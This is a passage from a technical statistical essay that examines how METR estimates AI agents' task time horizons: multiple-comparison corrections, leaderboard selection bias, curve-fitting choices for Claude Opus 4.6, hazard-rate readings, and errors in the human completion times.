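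The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive among all the tests at 5% or less, however the tests are related. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0125 for four comparisons. The threshold rises with each following p-value, and the procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

| p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
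|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No, so stop |
| 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | No, because the procedure has stopped |

All four comparisons would have been significant without the correction. With the older Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.0125 for every comparison, only the first would be significant, so Holm's method is better and has no added drawback.

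*Which Past Matters?* describes its comparisons as exploratory and does not adjust for their number. Only one interval in its table of five comparisons lies entirely above zero, from 0.028 to 0.632. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.035, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.01, so the result would not be significant after Holm's correction.

Holm's correction lowers power. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that imitate survey respondents, covers 37 models, which form 666 pairs. At Holm's strictest threshold, the minimum detectable effect with a sample of 100 rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Offsetting that increase would take about three times as much data. For 13 comparisons on METR's suite, the strictest threshold is 0.0038, and the power to detect a gain of 0.27 doublings falls from 20% to 4%.

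Someone who searches METR's table for significant gaps has to correct for every comparison they make, including the ones that weren't significant. The correction isn't needed if they decide in advance to test only whether Opus 4 beats o3.

### Why record holders look better than they are

Choosing the model with the longest estimated horizon introduces a bias even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose three models are equally able and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest favors the model with the luckiest error. The largest of three such errors is on average 0.85 standard deviations above zero, or 0.34 doublings, which makes the chosen model's horizon look about 26% longer than it is.

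Errors that the models share reduce this bias, because only the part that differs between models affects which one ranks first. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ, that part has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(1 − ρ).

| Equally able models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 38% | 26% | 16% |
| 10 | 53% | 35% | 21% |

xAI's Grok 4 shows how small a lead on METR's chart can be by comparison. On the old suite it had a horizon of 109 minutes, ahead of o3 at 94 and Opus 4 at 86. The errors on that suite were about half a doubling. If the three models were equally able and their errors correlated at 0.8, the best would still lead the second by 14% on average. Grok 4 led by 16%.

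METR publishes every estimate it considers reliable once a model is public, so it doesn't select models for doing well. The bias arises when a reader picks the highest estimate or draws a trend line through successive records. The line is then too high, but its slope is wrong only if the bias changes over time, for instance because each record is now picked from more models.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, 173 combinations of model and scaffold had attempted the same 500 tasks. Two combinations, Claude Opus 4.5 in two different scaffolds, tied for the lead at 79.2%. The paper estimates that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

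The method is a bootstrap that redraws fewer tasks than the benchmark has, about 270 from the 500. It ranks all the models by their scores on each redraw, then records how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled down to 500 tasks, is the estimated bias. Every model gets the same redrawn tasks, so the method accounts for errors the models share. An ordinary bootstrap would treat a lucky lead in the original data as real, so the redraws are kept small enough that new sampling noise is much larger than that lead.

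Xu and colleagues also tested the method by picking winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores on the first half were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

The 0.9 points can be compared only roughly with the 13 record increases, because they apply to the leaders in a snapshot from February 2026, when more entries were competing than for most of 2025. Each previous record was also inflated, so part of the bias cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. The redraws are safer evidence of how little separated the leaders, since each leader came first in only about 30% of them and the third-place entry came first in 26%.

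The bias nearly disappears when one model is clearly ahead, because luck then no longer determines which comes first. On a benchmark of 114 customer-service tasks in telecommunications, the leading group contained one model, and the correction was 0.18 points. On a similar benchmark of 50 airline tasks, the leading group contained five of the seven models, and the correction was 3.07 points.

Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks removes the bias, because those tasks weren't used to choose the winner. METR's enlarged suite was only partly such a test for Opus 4.5, which held the record on the old suite, because the two suites share so many tasks.

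## Claude Opus 4.6: how the choice of curve changes the estimate

On February 20, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes. On March 3 it lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes because it had corrected a mistake in the program that fits the curve. The tasks and the runs were the same. The correction lowered the estimate by 0.28 of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the pace METR had estimated in January.

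The revision looks small compared with the model's 95% interval, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that with one more or one fewer task, the February estimate might have been 8 or 20 hours. But the interval reflects only random variation in the tasks and runs. The bootstrap fits the same kind of curve to every resample, so if that kind of curve is wrong, every resulting estimate is wrong in much the same way.

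### The penalty behind the correction

The mistake concerned regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty for extreme parameter values from the quantity that a fit maximises. This helps when the data say little about a parameter. If an agent passed every task under an hour and failed every longer one, the best-fitting slope would be infinite, and a penalty would keep it finite. Until March, METR's program maximised

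*C* · *L* − β²

where *L* is the weighted log-likelihood (the total that measures how well the curve predicts the runs), β is the slope and *C* was set to 10. A smaller *C* gives the penalty more influence. METR corrected the mistake by raising *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible.

The penalty pulled every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that an agent does equally well on tasks of all lengths, which nobody expects.

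A hypothetical example shows why this raised some horizons and lowered others. Two agents attempt tasks of only two lengths, 15 minutes and 4 hours. Each length has a total weight of 0.5, and *C* is 10.

| Agent | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 50% horizon without the penalty | 50% horizon with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 10% | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 7.5 hours | 12.5 hours |

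For both agents, the penalty reduces the slope from 0.45 to 0.33. The strong agent's success rate is still above 50% at 4 hours, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The weak agent is already below 50% at 15 minutes, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at an even shorter task length. The strong agent's 80% horizon falls from 53 to 42 minutes, because that point lies between the two tested lengths, where the flatter curve is lower.

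The penalty METR actually used had the same effects on a smaller scale, and it generally lowered 80% horizons. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore exaggerated the gain in the 50% horizon.

### Failures on easy tasks

The curve for Opus 4.6 was still fairly flat after the penalty was corrected. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of 0.41. In its note of March 20, METR attributes much of this flatness to tasks that should be trivial for the model.

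The logistic curve predicts very few failures on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures count heavily against a steep curve. If a curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the run fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, ten times as much as if the curve had predicted a 50% chance. A few such failures can therefore flatten the whole curve, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep its far end from rising.

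To see how much this matters, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The two new horizons imply a slope of roughly 0.65.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks of up to 4 minutes. It says these results add almost no information about such a strong model, which would ideally be true, but they affect which curve fits better. At 2 minutes, the curve with the 12-hour horizon predicts 3% failures and the curve with the 9-hour horizon predicts 0.5%. The observed failure rate of about 2% therefore favours the flatter curve, which has the longer horizon.

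Most of this effect probably comes from tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, since METR found that leaving out the SWAA tasks, which take at most 30 seconds, changed horizons by less than 10%. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially in the experiment, presumably because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. But when two models are compared, the one that fails more often on easy tasks can get a longer 50% horizon just because of those failures.

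### One slope for all models

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Some curves allowed for more failures on easy tasks. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, which METR based loosely on research showing that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Other fits reduced the influence of surprising results by minimising squared errors. A few smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula.

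For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.6. All but the 50% horizon from METR's own curve are calculated from rounded percentages in METR's note.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, corrected | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| The same with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
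| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all models | 8.3 hours | 96 minutes |

All four 50% horizons are well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. But using the shared slope lowers METR's estimate by half a doubling, nearly as much as the gap between the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite.

METR arrived at the shared slope by a sensible route. Pulling slopes towards zero had been a mistake, but pulling each model's slope towards the average of all models might reduce noise. METR tried this with increasingly strong penalties, and the predictions for unseen tasks kept improving. In the limit, every model has the same slope β and differs only in a number α that describes how able it is:

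log-odds of success = α − β log₂ *t*

The 50% horizon is then 2^(α/β). For the 26 models in METR's later data, this fit has 27 parameters instead of 52.

METR used cross-validation to test the curve on unseen tasks. It hid one model's runs on one task family, fitted the curve to the remaining data, checked the curve's predictions against the hidden runs, and repeated this for every model and family. Hiding single tasks would have made the test too easy, because a close variant of the hidden task might still have been in the data used to fit the curve.

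METR scored the predictions by squared error and by logarithmic score, both of which are better when lower. For a predicted 80% chance of success, the squared error is 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The logarithmic score is 0.22 for a success and 1.61 for a failure, and it grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The shared slope had the best average on both scores.

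This is a good reason to prefer 8.3 hours to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Models may really differ in slope, but METR's data apparently determine each model's slope so poorly that fitting it separately adds more noise than information. The evidence is somewhat indirect, though, because the scores average over the whole suite. Few of its tasks take anywhere near 12 hours, and the curve that best predicts short tasks may not be the most accurate at the horizon.

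Choices about the data can change the estimate even when the curve stays the same. METR estimated that Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* fits the same form of curve to METR's published runs but processes them differently, and it estimates about 11 hours for Opus 4.6 and 17 hours for GPT-5.2. The paper isn't meant to rank models and doesn't discuss the reversal, which may come from the two analyses including different runs. Still, the reversal is a reason not to treat a twofold lead near the end of the suite as secure.

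### A curve that can bend

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in a reanalysis of October 2026. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models and took the fit with the shared slope as their baseline. In their first alternative, they replaced log₂ *t* with a function *f*:

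log-odds of success = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces whose slope can vary but is never negative. A longer task therefore never counts as easier, but doubling the human time can add a lot of difficulty at one length and hardly any at another.

METR had also tried monotone splines, fitting a separate one for each model, but these predicted unseen tasks no better than the shared slope did. Nguyen and Fithian think the problem was fitting each model separately. A single model's results are too sparse to determine the shape of a flexible curve, whereas a shared shape can be estimated from the results of all 26 models.

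Their spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The baseline is straight throughout, so it can't follow this flat stretch. The estimates change most for six models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. METR had concluded in March that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the intervals. That seems right for Opus 4.6, but for a model whose horizon falls in the flat stretch, the shape of the curve can matter more than the sampling of tasks.

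For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's fits are nearly the same as the baseline, so the main choice for Opus 4.6 is still whether to give it its own slope.

*BRIDGE* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This seems to contradict the flat stretch in METR's data, but the relationship in that data is also close to linear elsewhere, so a straight line could describe the overall pattern well and still miss a local bend.

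### Estimating difficulty from the results

A spline still gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. An item response model instead estimates the difficulty of each task from the results. Nguyen and Fithian's second alternative adds three parts to the difficulty of task *i*, written θ:

θᵢ = *f*(log₂ *t*ᵢ) + family effectᵢ + task effectᵢ

- *f*(log₂ *t*ᵢ) is the average difficulty of tasks with that human time.
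- The family effect is the same for all tasks in a family, so crossword puzzles can all be harder than their length suggests.
- The task effect is whatever else makes the task easier or harder than expected.

The log-odds of success in one run are then α − βθᵢ. The family effect replaces METR's rule of giving each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. If a model passes ten similar crossword tasks, the fit can attribute much of its success to the family being easy instead of treating the passes as ten separate successes.

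Even so, a model's ability and a task's difficulty don't fully determine how the model does on the task. One model may know the library that a task uses while an equally able model doesn't, and each will then tend to repeat its result across runs. This partly explains why 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous, when the baseline implies about 60%. Nguyen and Fithian therefore add a correlation between runs by the same model on the same task.

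The correlation, ρ, reduces the weight of repeated runs. For estimating an average, *n* runs are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, six runs would be worth only 1.7. A fit that assumes independence would greatly understate the uncertainty about a task that happened to get many runs.

To turn this back into a horizon, one has to decide whether an 80% chance at a given length means the chance on a task of typical difficulty or the average chance across all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of typical difficulty, but half of the one-hour tasks are easier by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2. Its chances on the two halves are then 97% and 35%, so it passes a random one-hour task only 66% of the time. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the gain on the easier tasks cancels the loss on the harder ones.

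Jonas Moss used the same distinction in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* to argue that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because he thought METR was reporting the horizon for typical tasks. METR's staff replied that they fit their curve to every task, easy or hard, so it already comes closer to describing a random task. Moss then withdrew that part of the argument.

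The exchange still shows how uncertain 80% horizons are. For a model that METR took to be Claude Opus 4.5 in its reply, Moss's fit gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Another item response model, built earlier by a METR statistician and also for random tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that Moss's fit overstated how much difficulty varies, because it included tasks whose human times are guesses. Nguyen and Fithian also average over easier and harder tasks when they compute a horizon.

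### Twelve scores on held-out families

A more flexible fit always describes the data it was fitted to at least as well as a less flexible one, so the fits again have to be tested on hidden tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups. They hid one group at a time from the fit, for all models at once, and predicted its results from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways.

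The first two scores are the logarithmic score and the squared error. The others evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failed run on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a successful run on a longer task. Extending the horizon to include another task lowers the expected penalty only if the agent's chance of success on that task is above 80%, so making the horizon too long or too short can't reduce the expected penalty. For a 50% horizon, both penalties are 0.5. The result at exactly 50% or 80% is noisy, so it was averaged over a band of 5 percentage points on either side.

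Each score has three versions, which weight every task equally, weight every family equally, or use METR's compromise between the two. Of the resulting twelve scores, the baseline beat METR's separate slopes on eleven, and the spline and the item response model each beat the baseline on all twelve.

Twelve wins out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the scores use the same runs and so tend to agree. Most of the improvement comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the margin of error is too wide to show any improvement. The evidence for a bend in the curve is fairly good, but for recent models these tests give little reason to choose the spline or the item response model over the simpler baseline.

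### Comparing models by ability

The flat stretch complicates comparing horizons in doublings. A model with a 15-minute horizon is 1.9 doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon. But in Nguyen and Fithian's fit, the model with the longer horizon has only slightly higher success rates, both on 15-second tasks and on 16-hour tasks.

The parameter α, which Nguyen and Fithian call the Rasch ability, avoids this problem. The name comes from a standard item response model in which all test-takers share one slope. A lead in ability adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of success on every task, whatever its length. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a shared slope of about 0.58, so a lead of one doubling in the baseline is a lead of 0.58 in ability, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.8. That would raise a success rate of 10% to 17%, 50% to 64%, and 80% to 88%.

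Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item response model to fit METR's chart, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons from the same item response model matched visibly less well. METR's chart may therefore measure ability more accurately than it measures task length. Someone who uses it to rank models loses little accuracy, but its time axis is misleading between about 2 and 30 minutes.

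For a paired comparison, an analyst can refit the shared-slope equation to each bootstrap sample and record the difference in α between the two models. Sharing the slope also makes infinite horizons much rarer, because a curve whose slope is estimated from all models will almost always fall to 50%.

The drawback is that ability has no natural unit. "Ahead by 0.58" means little to most readers, whereas "twice the horizon" seems clear even when it misleads. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI has the same drawback. It also uses item response theory but doesn't convert ability into human time, so it can combine many benchmarks that have no human timings.

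Describing each model by a single ability also assumes that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. Its horizon drops 40% when the publicly available tasks are excluded, and METR traced most of that drop to four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on those tasks, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. How much that strength should count depends on how common such problems are in the work one cares about, not on the choice of curve.

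### Reading the curve as a failure rate

All these fits treat a task as a single hurdle of a certain height. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different interpretation in 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), a long task is a chain of small steps, and the agent has to get through all of them. If it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

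*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life. This is why an agent with a one-day horizon can't simply do two days of work by working twice. It has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work and a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He found that the half-life curve, which has one parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as the two-parameter logistic curve, though he did not run a formal comparison.

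The proposal works less well for later models. The table compares it with METR's corrected logistic curve for Opus 4.6, using a 50% horizon of 12 hours for both.

| Human time | Half-life | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

With the same 50% horizon, the half-life curve gives an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, compared with 70 minutes on METR's curve. For anyone who needs 99% reliability, the horizon is 10 minutes on the half-life curve and 19 seconds on METR's, a difference of about a factor of 30.

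In February 2026, Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A hazard rate is a failure rate of this kind. The new evidence came from fits of the Weibull curve, which has a second parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls with time. The rate seemed to fall for leading models, and even faster for people. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%.

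A falling rate might mean, for instance, that an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour has understood the task and is less likely to go wrong afterwards. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) shows that the curve can't establish this.

Suppose there are two kinds of task, in equal numbers at every length. The agent has a half-life of 1 hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. Its failure rate is constant during each task.

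| Human time | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failure per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 15% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 5% |

As tasks get longer, successes on the harder kind become rarer, until nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind. This shift alone makes the overall failure rate appear to drop from 27% to 5% per hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

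The November paper proves more generally that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

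*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a reading with no failure rate at all. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the winner of a contest from two ratings, as in chess. If the agent's strength is *h*^β and the task's is *t*^β, the agent wins with probability

*h*^β / (*h*^β + *t*^β),

which is METR's logistic curve in another form, provided that β is measured with natural logarithms. A task that takes twice as long is then a stronger opponent, and nothing follows about when in the task the agent fails. This reading fits the data about as well as Ord's original one.

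### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can show whether an agent passes the same tasks each time, which the curve leaves out. An agent that passes half of its runs on tasks of a certain length would pass two runs in a row on 25% of those tasks if it had an even chance on each one, but on 50% if it always passed half of the tasks and always failed the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* turns this into a test. It assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task is

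*p* = e^(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

- *Z* is how hard the task is for its length.
- *s* sets the scale of time.
- *k* describes the failure rate during the task: constant if *k* = 1, rising if *k* is larger and falling if it is smaller.

The chance that two independent runs both succeed is *p*². Squaring *p* doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1), an agent should pass a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it passes a two-hour task once. The curves for one success and for two in a row are 1/*k* doublings of task length apart, so a gap of less than one doubling suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, and a larger gap suggests that it falls.

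The estimated distance for Opus 4.6 is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.93. This means the model is about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass an 87-minute task once. Nine of the ten leading models on the enlarged suite have intervals entirely below one, as do all five on the old suite. This suggests rising failure rates, the opposite of what the Weibull fits seemed to show.

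This result is fragile, however. Runs launched together might agree only because they share a technical fault. Using only pairs of runs from different batches widens the interval for Opus 4.6 to between 0.27 and 1.05, which includes one, the value for a constant rate. When the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals lies entirely below one. The test also assumes that difficulty varies equally at every task length.

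Reading *k* as a change during a task also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. This can't be checked with METR's data, and long tasks may be a different kind of work. If their difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need to do them, *k* will be above one even if agents are no more likely to fail late in a task than early. Separating these two explanations would take an experiment in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut to several lengths.

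## Human completion times: how well they are measured and how well they predict difficulty

All the curves fitted to METR's runs treat each task's human completion time as exact. If METR recorded two hours for tasks that take people one hour, an agent with a true horizon of one hour would get a published horizon of two hours, whatever curve METR used. Even with accurate human times, a horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is true in some fields and doubtful in others.

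### Timed attempts and expert guesses

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's usual four or so timed attempts gave no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, for instance because too few people succeeded. METR used an expert's value for those tasks instead. In the original suite, it estimated about 24 of 170 human times, or 14%, so the share has roughly doubled.

METR relied on expert estimates of human time far more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and experts estimated the other 26. Estimates cover 29% of all 228 tasks, or about 66, so about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks have estimated times. A horizon of twelve hours therefore depends mostly on estimates, while GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes depends mostly on timed attempts.

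According to METR, the professionals who make the timed attempts have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, the AI researcher Nathan Witkin criticises these measurements because he considers it unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from so few people in one social network. METR recruited the 140 people who attempted HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 study and gets about three per task. The same person often supplied times for several tasks.

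Witkin also objects to METR's hourly pay of $50 to $100, because people earned more if they worked more slowly. However, METR also gave anyone who completed a task a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. A second bonus, for the fastest person to complete the task, was their full hourly rate times the same average.

Suppose a person is paid $75 an hour for a task that takes people four hours on average. Working an extra hour earns $75, while being the fastest earns $300. Taking the extra hour therefore pays only if it lowers the chance of being the fastest by less than 25 percentage points. This gives a strong candidate good reason to hurry. But with four people per task, the average chance of being the fastest is only 25%, and someone who expects to lose has little to gain from speed. Witkin's suspicion that the times are too long is plausible for the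 slower people, though the bonuses make the problem smaller than it would be with hourly pay alone.

Witkin has two further objections to the tasks. The first is that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Of the 35 task families that he could match to the 2025 study, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of tasks that were themselves public. This probably has little effect on most models' horizons, since only Claude Opus 4.6's changed much when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Witkin also thinks METR's headline result should be the success rate on the messier half of the tasks, because no model in the study passed more than 30% of them. But that percentage can't replace a horizon unless we also know how long those tasks take people.

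The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* quotes the original version of Witkin's critique, which called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". Whether that is fair depends on what the evaluation is for. Timing only a few people per task causes random errors that partly average out across tasks. If the people timed are similar throughout, the error is systematic and doesn't average out, though it may affect all models alike.

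### A reanalysis with uncertain human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted pseudonymously on LessWrong on November 29, measured both effects. It treats the human times as uncertain, accounting for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and the rough estimates used for tasks that nobody completed. It then carries this uncertainty through to the models' horizons and the doubling time.

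| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Shift all times by the size of the spread between people | Horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or less than two weeks at METR's January estimate of 131 days.

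Errors in the human times, which rest on three or four people, widen the interval around a horizon by only 14% on a log scale. The increase is this small because independent errors combine by their squares. The human times add 30% to the variance of a horizon, and the square root of 1.30 is 1.14. An interval that extended a factor of 2 each way now extends a factor of 2.2.

The factor of 2.3 helps to explain why the increase isn't larger. Multiplying every human time by a number multiplies every horizon by the same number, so the spread between people must be about a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If that is a standard deviation, the geometric mean of three people's times has a standard error of 1.2/√3, or 0.69 doublings. If the recorded time is two hours, the true time could easily be 1¼ or 3¼ hours. But over 30 tasks with independent errors, the error in the average would shrink to 0.69/√30,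 or 0.13 doublings, which is about 9%. In practice it shrinks less, because one person's times affect several tasks.

Witkin is therefore right that the human time for any single task is poorly known, but this adds only modestly to the uncertainty of a horizon. Systematic error is more serious, because if the people in METR's network are unusually fast or slow, every horizon on the chart could be wrong by a factor of two, and the published intervals would not reflect it.

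ErnestScribbler discloses that an AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis. The code is public, but the exact percentages are worth checking independently. The general pattern is easier to trust because it follows from how errors average out.

### What to do with failed attempts

METR excludes failed attempts from its human times. In the 2025 study, these were about half of all attempts on the longer tasks. Excluding them can make a task look quicker than it is, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up.

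Suppose one person completes a task in 1 hour, another in 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6. METR's human time is 2 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But the third person would have needed more than 6 hours, if they could do the task at all. Counting that attempt as exactly 6 hours would raise the geometric mean to 2.9 hours.

Another method is to divide the time of the successful attempts by the success rate. If every attempt takes two hours and two-thirds of them succeed, an employer pays for three hours of work per success on average. METR used this method in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, its July 2025 study of other fields. For a test in which agents operate a computer, it divided all human times by 0.7236 because people succeeded in 72.36% of attempts.

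METR did not apply this correction to its own tasks because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. That is a sensible reason not to count every failure in full. The overall success rate was 51%, so dividing by it would roughly double the human times, a larger increase than the 28% to 47% in the reanalysis. But leaving out all the failures probably biases METR's horizons somewhat downward.

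### Familiarity with the work

METR believes that its human times are too long overall, because the people it hires lack the context of people who do similar work every day. On METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. That is far more than the reanalysis found for failed attempts or for the spread between contractors.

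At least part of this difference comes from METR's choice to measure newcomers, not from error. The comparison is fair in the sense that the agents also start without background knowledge. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that this choice removes an advantage people have in real jobs, where they use context that an AI may lack. Both points seem right. An employer who wants to replace an experienced employee should expect a much shorter horizon than the one on METR's chart.

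Familiarity may also account for part of the gap between METR's chart and companies' own records. Naam calculates from such records that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's horizons gives values 41 and 33 times as long. Naam mentions that experts in a field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the companies' task lengths refer to experts who are ten times faster, other causes, such as messier work, would have to explain the remaining factor of three or four.

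### When errors cancel

Suppose all of METR's human times are too long by the same factor *c*. This adds log₂ *c* to the logarithm of every task's time. The fitted curve depends only on log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*, so the fit is just as good if log₂ *h* also rises by log₂ *c*. The slope stays the same, and every horizon is *c* times too long. For two models A and B, the gap is then

(log₂ *h*_A + log₂ *c*) − (log₂ *h*_B + log₂ *c*) = log₂ *h*_A − log₂ *h*_B.

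The error disappears from the comparison, however large it is. It also disappears from the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length behaves differently. Suppose the recorded and true times are related by

log₂ *t*_recorded = *a* + *b* log₂ *t*_true.

If *b* is above 1, METR overstates the times of long tasks by a larger factor than those of short ones. The horizons follow the same equation as the task times, so subtracting one model's horizon from the other's removes *a* but leaves a recorded gap that is *b* times the true gap.

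The next table applies both kinds of error to METR's estimates from January 2026. In the third column, every recorded human time is twice the true time. In the last column, the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, and the error grows steadily until tasks recorded as eight hours really take four.

| | Published | True value if all times are doubled | True value if the error grows with length |
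|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.8 min | 3.0 min |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 107 min | 117 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 160 min | 168 min |
| Gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5.9 doublings | 5.9 doublings | 5.3 doublings |
| Lead of Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 43% |

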